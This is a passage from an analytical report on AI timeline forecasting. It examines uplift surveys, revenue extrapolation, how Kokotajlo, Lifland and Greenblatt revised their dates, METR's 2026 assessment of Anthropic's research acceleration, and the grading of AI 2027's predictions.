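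Surveys give larger numbers. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents estimated that, as of March, AI made their work twice as valuable and made them three times as fast. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 times for Mythos Preview.

| Evidence for the present uplift | Uplift | Months to an uplift of 20, at 5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| METR's experiment, new developers | 1.04 | 44 |
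| METR's experiment, returning developers | 1.22 | 32 |
| METR's survey, value of work | 2 | 21 |
| METR's survey, speed | 3 | 16 |
| Anthropic's employees, Mythos Preview | 4 | 13 |

Subtracting one makes the method very sensitive when AI hardly helps. The difference between 1.04 and 1.22 barely affects an engineer's working day, but it moves the date by a year.

Anthropic's figure is also difficult to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the company means by productivity. On one reading, AI helps Anthropic as much as if each technical employee could do four hours of work in every hour without it. Greenblatt says he would radically shorten his timelines if he believed that. An engineer can also write code four times as fast without speeding up the company's research by the same amount, since experiments still take time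 to run.

Kokotajlo based the doubling time partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's contribution, the uplift above 1, therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling about every two months. He lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and then to five, partly to take account of Lifland's and Greenblatt's slower estimates.

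Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but overestimating by a constant factor wouldn't change the doubling time. If their estimates were always twice too high, the date would be one doubling, or five months, later. Even if their first answer was accurate and the later one was twice too high, AI's contribution would still have doubled every 2.7 months. The surveys are therefore better evidence of fast growth than of the present level, though they cover only one company over a short period.

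METR's survey points to slower growth. Respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025 and reported 2 a year later, so the gain above 1 doubled every seven months. They expected an uplift of only 2.5 by March 2027, which would mean a doubling every 20 months. Going from 2 to 20 would take about two and a half years at the first rate and more than seven at the second. Respondents were estimating the value of their work, which METR expects to rise less than their speed, and their memories and predictions may be poor. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had misjudged AI's benefits in METR's earlier research.

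The AI Futures Project's full model uses the present uplift and its growth rate to estimate how capable AI must be to automate all coding and when it will reach that level. AI's contribution grows roughly exponentially at first, then faster as full automation approaches. The method still requires a guess about the shape of the curve, but its result depends less on that guess than a forecast based on time horizons does.

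### Extrapolating revenue

The other new method estimates the annualised revenue of the leading AI company from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it reaches the automated coder, then use the fitted curve to convert that revenue into an ECI score. The model then estimates when AI will reach that score.

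At 15 points a year, a threshold of ten times today's revenue is one year away and a threshold of a hundred times is two years away. So a forecaster who is unsure of the required revenue by a factor of ten is unsure of the date by a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow soon and uses a median of five to seven times a year. At that rate, each tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months.

Tying revenue to the ECI instead of the calendar means the model can account for slower construction of data centres or for AI speeding up research. Revenue is still an imperfect measure of capability, because a company can also earn more by using a larger share of its computing power to serve customers or by raising its profit margin on each answer. Revenue and the ECI have both risen over the same few years, so their close fit doesn't show that another 15 points will bring another tenfold increase in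 revenue.

The link between revenue and coding in particular is also unclear. Customers might pay for chatbots, customer service or search, and a company could automate its own engineers before it sold the tool to anyone. Revenue may also be hard to forecast. In Epoch's survey, forecasters who predicted several benchmarks within a few points were wrong about revenue by almost a factor of two after one year. The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight of the three methods.

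### Do three matching answers make the date more certain?

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date for the automated coder. He had guessed the inputs without calculating what dates they would produce, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. He made his final forecast slightly narrower than the model's.

He has a point, because the methods can fail in different ways. A flaw in METR's tasks wouldn't affect revenue, and employees exaggerating in a survey wouldn't affect measured time horizons. If one method had been badly wrong, its date would probably have differed from the others.

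But all three could agree and still share a mistake. They use the same model and the same projections of computing power and of how much AI will speed up research. The same person also chose the inputs, after years of thinking about when AGI would arrive. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs, so any agreement among his own dates is weaker evidence.

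In a rough calculation with Kokotajlo's one-year threshold and four-month doubling time, the plain exponential gives May 2029, a year later than the simple uplift method. If each doubling is 8% shorter than the last, which is close to the full model's default, the date becomes July 2028. With his earlier three-year threshold, the plain exponential gives December 2029. The full model includes much more than this, but the choice of threshold and of how quickly doublings shorten can make the two methods' dates nearly agree or differ by more than a year, and METR's data don't determine either choice.

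If the three methods' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the methods would count as only 1.5 independent ones. Averaging them would reduce the uncertainty in the date by 18%, compared with 42% if they were independent, so only a slightly narrower forecast is defensible. The agreement would be more persuasive if three people had each chosen the inputs for one method without seeing one another's dates.

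## How have forecasters changed their dates after new releases?

In July 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt predicted in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* that the model would have a 50% time horizon of 2.75 hours (his median estimate). He started from o3's 1.5 hours and assumed a doubling time of four months, which gives three hours by August. He then subtracted 15 minutes, partly because of early reports about GPT-5 and because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had scored lower than he expected. He would have counted anything above six hours as a large jump, which he thought plausible but unlikely.

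METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. This was 0.27 doublings below Greenblatt's prediction, or about a month of progress at his rate of one doubling every four months. One reader pointed out that excluding spurious failures would raise the figure to 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly what Greenblatt had predicted.

Greenblatt (2025) lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He explained in a short social media post that GPT-5 was slightly below trend and that he had not seen fast progress in 2025.

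The small miss can explain very little of the cut, and even the absence of a large jump explains less than half. Suppose he had given such a jump a 10% chance, and that it would have raised his probability for 2029 to 40%. His 25% was an average over both cases, so without the jump he should have been at 23.3%:

0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 23.3% = 25%

Even if the jump would have raised his probability to 60%, its absence would justify lowering it only to 21%. At least six points of the ten-point drop must have had another cause.

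Greenblatt's reasons for changing his forecast after GPT-5 came mostly from the months before its release. At the start of 2025, he thought that more reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress. By July, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had fallen somewhat short of that expectation, larger pretraining runs had not yet produced much better models, and OpenAI had released nothing substantially better than o3 at software engineering in the seven months since announcing it. Greenblatt wrote at the time that he might have changed his forecast too little in response. His prediction for GPT-5 already assumed that 2025 would not bring very fast progress, but he had not adjusted his forecast for 2029 to match.

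His new forecast for 2029 depended on three estimates. He gave AI a 25% chance of completing month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks it can complete to double every 96 days. He then expected AI to need more than another year to automate research engineering, and perhaps 3 to 18 months after that to automate the rest of AI research.

The forecast for 2033 moved less because the same data also included evidence for AI within a decade. Horizons had grown at least as fast as their long-run trend, which made it less likely that progress had levelled off soon after GPT-4. Greenblatt took probability away from the years before 2029 and moved half of it to 2029–2032 and half to later years.

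### Greenblatt's reversal in 2026

About six months later, in early 2026, he reversed that change. He put the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 26%, slightly above his original estimate.

New models mattered more this time. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex both did significantly better than he expected. He gave this little weight, since some models are bound to be large improvements, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again. He had also seen AIs complete software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler written almost entirely by Claude. He expected companies to increase their training compute substantially in 2026, and he thought better software for organising the models' work would make them more useful. He had expected AI progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster.

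Part of the revision corrected a mistake about which tasks are hard for AI. He had underestimated how much longer AI's time horizon is on tasks where it can easily check its work. When he made the revision, he thought growth on these tasks had already become superexponential, somewhat earlier than his median guess.

He added in a footnote that his forecast would have moved earlier even if this had happened exactly on his median date. The two-step example from the beginning of this report shows why he is right, and why this doesn't violate the rule that expected news shouldn't change a forecast. Each step had a median of two years and a 30% chance of taking six, and the median for both together was seven years. If the forecaster learns that the first step will take exactly two years, the median for the whole falls to four, because one of the two possible long delays has been ruled out. When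 a step does take six years, the date moves much later.

Greenblatt also noted, as evidence against early dates, that AIs still had poor judgement in many areas and that their judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks. He warned that his numbers were unstable, since he had moved his forecast moderately later in the previous week just by thinking about the question more.

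Comparisons of his forecasts also have to account for the milestone. Alongside full automation, the point at which firing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%, he now forecast "AI R&D parity", the point at which a company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. Parity is easier to reach, and he gave it a 30% chance by the end of 2028. Comparing that 30% with his earlier 15% for full automation would overstate the change by about four points. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031.

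### Two forecast histories

The AI Futures Project has reconstructed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI. The tables also include the April 2026 revision, which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

**Kokotajlo**

| When | AGI median | Stated reason | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 | Starting point |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Raised the chance by 2040 to 40% | No cause recorded |
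| November 2020 | 2030 | Gave this date for a "point of no return" | Different milestone |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None | No cause recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Had just joined OpenAI | New job, no argument recorded |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's work on the gap between benchmarks and real jobs; smaller gains from pretraining | Other people's argument, recent progress |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt after GPT-5 | Other people's argument |
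| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* | Recent progress |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None | No cause recorded |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster doubling time, newer models, lower horizon requirement | Model results, changed parameters |

**Lifland**

| When | AGI median | Stated reason | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Similar to another forecaster's estimate | Starting point |
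| July 2022 | 2050 | Had underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU | Model results |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and another researcher's revised forecast | Model results, other people's argument |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner | Other people's views |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the *AI 2027* forecasting model; high scores on RE-Bench | New formula, model results |
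| April 2025 | 2031 | Results from both versions of that model | New formula |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down | Corrected formula, new experiment |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from its successor | New formula |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Moved the successor's AGI date 18 months earlier because it left out automated hardware research | Judgement about the formula |
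| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster doubling time, newer models | Model results, changed parameters |

Kokotajlo's date went from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, but the first date was for AGI and the second was for the point after which people could no longer prevent a catastrophe, so the record doesn't show how much he changed his mind about AGI. His 2018 figure is also a guess based on a single probability, and Lifland has twice forgotten exactly why he changed his date. These histories are good evidence of what the two men believed, but weaker evidence of why they believed it.

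Forecasters surprisingly rarely cite new releases as reasons for changing their dates. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from the end of 2022 until early 2025. He worked at OpenAI at the time of the release, so he probably had less to learn from it than outsiders did. Keeping the same date was also a forecast about progress, because the expected wait shrank from four and a half years to two and a half. Between February 2025 and January 2026, his date moved later by two and a half years, and the expected wait grew from about three and a half years to five.

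Lifland's dates have mostly followed his formal models since late 2024. He delayed his forecast by two years in July 2025, before GPT-5 was released, and later by another two years because he replaced the forecasting model. Each delay was larger than his April 2026 change, for which new releases were a major reason. A reader who saw only the dates could easily have mistaken both delays for disappointment with the latest AI.

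### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* group had pushed back its predicted dates. An *Inc* headline claimed that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, retells the *Guardian*'s version, in which fully autonomous coding moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and superintelligence was now expected in 2034.

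These reports compare the group's old most likely year with the date its new model gives when run with median inputs. Those two kinds of date can differ by years even when nobody has changed their mind.

The newspapers also presented results based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. The group's website showed those results by default and said whose inputs they used. In January the two men's AGI medians were four years apart, so this error alone could make Kokotajlo's forecast appear to have moved much later. The group has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

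| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, autonomous coding | 2027 | early 2030s | three years or more |
| Newspapers, superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | seven years |
| Kokotajlo's AGI median | 2028 | December 2030 | two and a half years |
| Lifland's AGI median | 2031 | January 2035 | three and a half years |

Both forecasts had therefore moved later, Lifland's substantially. But a reader who followed only the superintelligence dates would have thought that Kokotajlo had moved almost three times as far as he had. Antena 3 included the information needed to see the problem, since it described 2027 as a most likely estimate and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines were already longer than that at publication.

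### The April 2026 update

Three months later, the forecasts shifted back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's first quarterly update, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The group listed several causes. It switched to METR's revised task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one.

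A plain exponential gives a rough idea of how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. The table shows the wait, starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 68 months | 49 months |
| 1 year | 59 months | 43 months |

Together the two changes shorten the wait by about 25 months. The faster doubling time accounts for 16 to 18 of those months and the lower requirement for 6 to 9, depending on which change is applied first. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by only about 18 months. His full model also includes AI speeding up research and doublings that become easier, so its wait was already shorter and the same changes remove fewer months.

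Opus 4.6 affected the group's forecast mainly through the impression it made, since its measured 80% horizon was barely longer than GPT-5.2's. Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all helped persuade the group that the fast trend since 2024 was continuing. Some of the move towards earlier dates would have happened without any new releases that winter, because the group also adopted a faster doubling time after METR's revised suite showed faster growth than the old one and after analysing the existing data more closely.

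Lifland's median moved about 20 months earlier, although he reported no change to his required horizon. Shortening his six-year wait in proportion to the new doubling time would account for roughly 13 of those months. The rest presumably came from the revised measurements and the newer models.

Besides benchmarks, the group considered the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached more than $2.5 billion a year on an annualised basis nine months after its release. It also considered that some AI company researchers whom it respects were still predicting automated AI research sooner than it did. It gave their views only a little weight, since many other researchers expect it later. But it argued that if nobody at these companies had thought coding could be automated by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do counts slightly in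 favour.

### A new condition in August

The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, which the group published on 16 August, moved the dates only slightly earlier. It also changed what the dates mean, because all the forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down.

The old forecasts did not treat deliberate slowdowns consistently. The group's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for them, but the authors had not thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Comparing forecasts from before and after August 2026 may therefore mix two different questions, and the size of the error depends on the author.

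Suppose a forecaster thinks an automated coder has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down. She also sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would certainly delay it beyond that date. Her overall probability that it arrives by then is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. If she published the 40% in April and the 50% in August, she would seem to have become more confident, even though she had learned nothing new.

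The August update also allows a rare comparison of a forecaster's judgement with a model's result. In April 2025 the forecasting model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 because he suspected the model had undiscovered mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He still sets his forecast later than the new model's result for the same reason, but by a smaller margin because the group has tested this model more thoroughly. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, made a similar adjustment. His run of the model gave a 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60%.

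### November 2026: a report, not a release

Within three months the group had revised its dates far more than it had after any public release. METR published a report on 5 November after investigating Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks. The report's evidence included models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

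METR put the overall acceleration at about twofold and guessed that perhaps 80% of it came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their August forecasting model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive.

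Five days after METR's report, all of them expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After the report, they also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

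They used several methods to reach the new dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
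| Keep only the forecasting model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method counts simulated paths, as described earlier. It works well if the observation is accurate and the forecasting model describes the world properly, but neither is certain here. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, AI alone would account for a speed-up of 1.24 to 2.6 times, and the low end of that range would have been much less surprising in August.

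This uncertainty can change the estimate substantially. Suppose a forecaster had expected a speed-up of 1.2 times, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7. She treats METR's range as a 90% interval, and both distributions as normal on a logarithmic scale. Combining them gives a best estimate of 1.4 times, because the measurement is about as uncertain as her original forecast. Keeping only the runs at 1.7 would ignore the measurement's uncertainty. However, someone who gets a result that was so unlikely under their model should also trust the model less, which moves the estimate back towards METR's figure. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

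The methods are less independent than they look because several extend data from Anthropic, and some depend on its employees' opinions of how much AI helps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

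Naam found short time horizons in OpenAI's and Google's own research work and drew the opposite conclusion. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released anything as detailed. His evidence and METR's mostly cover different companies and measure different things, so a forecaster has no good reason to use only one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted METR's general conclusion but not all of the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people now expected superintelligence that year. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

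### Were larger groups any better?

Larger groups of forecasters have mostly expected slower progress than has occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP that forecasts the course of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with actual results.

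| Measure | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3.1 hours in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
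| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic on the whole. Todd thinks people would have done quite well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months.

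However, before the end of 2026, this comparison was bound to make cautious forecasters look bad, because a benchmark score that passes a December prediction in April already proves it too low, while a prediction that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. METR's new tasks also raised the time-horizon result. By the rough adjustment made earlier, it would have been about two hours on the old suite, below the panel's prediction of three. But at four months per doubling, horizons would have reached three hours by midsummer, so the panel would still have been too slow.

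Todd's account of his own mistakes is more useful than the scores. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or return to the old rate, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Over 18 months, a seven-month doubling time produces 2.6 doublings and a four-month one produces 4.5, so a forecast in the middle is about 3.5. If the fast trend continues, that forecast will be too low by a factor of two, even though choosing the middle was reasonable. By the end of 2025 Todd had moved to the faster trend, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

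He had also misread low benchmark scores. Scores on many benchmarks follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He had treated the first gain like going from 10% to 12%.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. This is strong evidence that the researchers underestimated AI in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about their dates for automating other work, for the same reason that a good benchmark score does not establish when AI will replace engineers.

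### Overreaction or slow learning?

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. The reversal alone doesn't show a mistake, even if it looks erratic, because a forecaster who follows the evidence has to change direction when new evidence points the other way.

Greenblatt's forecasts for the start of 2029 suit the test of excess movement described earlier because they give probabilities for a fixed milestone by a fixed date. He went from 25% to 15% and then to 26%, and the squares of those changes add up to 0.022. A rational forecaster who starts at 25% should expect the squared changes to total 0.19 by the time the answer is known, so his total was about an eighth of that. He may have changed his mind between the three published forecasts, but they show no sign of overreaction.

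The median dates cannot be tested in the same way, but Lifland's AGI median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of all five being earlier would have been about 3%. A forecaster who keeps getting surprised in the same direction has usually been adjusting too slowly. Lifland had a reason to adjust slowly, because in 2021 he assumed that people who work on AI are biased towards early dates. Alternatively, progress may just have been unusually fast during those years.

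A more uncertain forecast moves further in response to the same evidence, so later reversals are larger. The AI Futures Project, when asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecast, said that it should on average, but that evidence for later dates might widen it. Growth in computing power is slower further into the future, so a delay spreads the remaining probability over more years. By moving its forecast later in 2025, the group may therefore have made it easier to shift in 2026.

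Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions were late. He argues that the companies had already been saying publicly that their internal progress was fast, and that people should not have waited for METR to confirm it. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

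He is right that people should have updated their forecasts when Anthropic published this estimate. But the company has a commercial interest in seeming to be ahead, and its estimate came from its own data. A forecaster could reasonably have given it limited weight in September and then updated again when METR did its own investigation and reached a similar figure. Someone who ignored the first estimate and then treated the second as certain would have reacted too little and then too much.

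## Can a detailed scenario serve as the yardstick for progress?

Besides using benchmark trends, Kokotajlo compares the world with a concrete, dated scenario he has already written about how AI will develop. If events have gone in a different direction, the scenario is no use as a yardstick. If they are roughly following it, he estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario and stretches or shrinks the remaining dates to match.

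In 2021 he had published a similar scenario for the next five years, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* considers a remarkable success. Its errors went in both directions. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't come. Measuring progress against that scenario as a single speed would have hidden these differences.

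### The grades

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored 15 numerical predictions using results up to the end of 2025. The overall pace was about 0.65, where 1 means that reality is progressing as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how this works. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October. Counting from the start of April, that took up to three months in the story and six or seven in reality, so real progress was 0.43 to 0.5 times as fast as in the story. The authors' figure is 0.44.

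| Measure | *AI 2027* | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | About a fifth of the predicted gain |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Central run with a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly ahead | 1.04 |
| The same horizon | The mistaken published curve | Well behind | 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |
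| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Growth from an early-2025 estimate | About the level assumed for early 2025 | 0.17 |

The revenue pace is derived from Lifland's remark that the paces for revenue and valuation averaged 0.8. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the size of the largest training run. The authors were very unsure, but their best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5 (February 2025).

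They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. Companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, and few people used them regularly. Coding agents worked more independently and became a real business, with Claude Code's annualised revenue exceeding $500 million by September 2025. But the story put the leading company three to nine months ahead, while they estimated the real lead at no more than two months. Kokotajlo also agreed with a reader that companies were releasing their best models sooner after building them than the story had suggested.

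These grades are weaker evidence than the numerical ones. The authors admit that some of the predictions were already true at publication. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked how the predictions about Agent-1, the story's late-2025 model, could be mostly right when the group's own graph seemed to give Agent-1 a time horizon of between a week and a month. No real model was close to that. Perhaps descriptions such as "great at helping with AI research" fit models of very different strength.

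In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and got a pace of 0.7 to 0.9, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. It thought the story's early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter much less so. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies were not secure against attackers that their counterparts in the story could resist. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the predicted six.

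### From a pace to a date

To turn a pace into a date, the authors stretch the time between the story's beginning and the milestone:

date = start + (date in the story − start) / pace

They said in August that a pace of 0.75 would bring the automated coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo added that 0.6 would mean early 2028. Anyone who tries this with the superhuman coder of March 2027 gets later dates. The authors' calculation starts at 2025.25, the beginning of April 2025, and puts the milestone at 2027.0, the beginning of January:

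2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 = 2027.58

| Pace | Milestone on 1 January 2027 | Milestone in mid-March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | March 2028 | July 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.7 | October 2027 | January 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | June 2027 |

The automated coder is the easier milestone, so it makes sense to put it before the superhuman coder. But the group defined the automated coder only after writing the story, so placing it in January 2027 was a later judgement. That judgement makes the date about three months earlier at a pace of 0.75 and four months earlier at 0.6.

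The formula also assumes that reality will follow the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed. The authors doubt this because they expect growth in computing power and in the research workforce to slow. In February, a pace of 0.65 implied that the scenario's year of takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for the slowdown moved that period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The August formula makes no such allowance, so mid-2027 is probably too early even if 0.75 is right. Kokotajlo gave the result little weight and moved his forecast for the automated coder only one month earlier because of it.

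### Slower, or just late?

The formula treats every shortfall as slower progress, although some of it may be a fixed delay. The low score for AI's effect on software research is the clearest case. Second Thoughts, a blog that reviewed the scenario in 2026, argued that this was the most important measure and that the overall 65% mostly reflected less relevant ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had overestimated the effect in early 2025, before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo said it had since grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level. (Lifland described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, which would be 0.83. He was explaining why the number was so low, so he presumably meant 0.17.)

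An invented example shows how a wrong starting level can produce such a score. Suppose the authors thought that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.10 in April 2025 and expected this to rise by 0.01 a month. It really started at 1.03 and rose at the same rate. After nine months it is 1.12, which the story reached after two months, so the pace is 2/9, or 0.22. After 18 months it is 1.21, which the story reached after 11, so the pace is 0.61. The score has almost tripled, but the real growth rate never changed and was always equal to the predicted one. Reality was simply seven months late throughout:

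pace = 1 − delay / time since the start

A constant delay could also explain much of the improvement in the overall grade. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, Greenblatt judged that the world in October 2025 was roughly four months behind the scenario. If that delay had stayed the same, the pace would have been 0.38 in mid-October, 0.56 at the end of December and 0.76 in mid-August 2026, almost exactly Kokotajlo's 0.75. With the same delay, an automated coder due in January 2027 would arrive in May, three months before the date the formula gives.

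The worst-scoring measure may also have caught up. In the story, AI speeds up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. After METR's investigation of Anthropic that November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. This estimate is very uncertain, covers only one company, and doesn't measure exactly the same thing as the story's figure, but it is hard to reconcile with a lasting pace of 0.17.

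### Which predictions count?

The overall pace depends heavily on how the authors average the predictions. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, an input to AI progress, and they mostly wanted to know what AI could do with it. This gave a pace of 0.58 to 0.66. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. With the January milestone, a pace of 0.58 leads to April 2028 and 0.84 to May 2027, so the choice of average alone can move the date by 11 months.

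Averaging paces also gives an earlier date than averaging the dates they imply. For example, the time horizon's pace is 1.04 and the research speed-up's is 0.17. Their mean is about 0.6, which puts the automated coder in early 2028. Taken separately, the first pace implies a wait of 20 months from April 2025 and the second a wait of more than ten years, and the average of those waits ends in 2031. Neither date is obviously right, because the milestone might need every part of the story to happen or only some of them.

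The list of predictions also changed between the two gradings. In August the authors removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. The first group included SWE-bench Verified, one of the worst misses, so removing it should have raised the pace. Dropping that benchmark was reasonable, since OpenAI had said in February that it no longer measured coding ability well. Removing the computing predictions probably lowered the pace, as most had been on schedule. The authors also began to estimate the research speed-up separately for public and internal models. The rise from 0.65 to between 0.7 and 0.9 therefore reflects both faster progress and changes to the grading.

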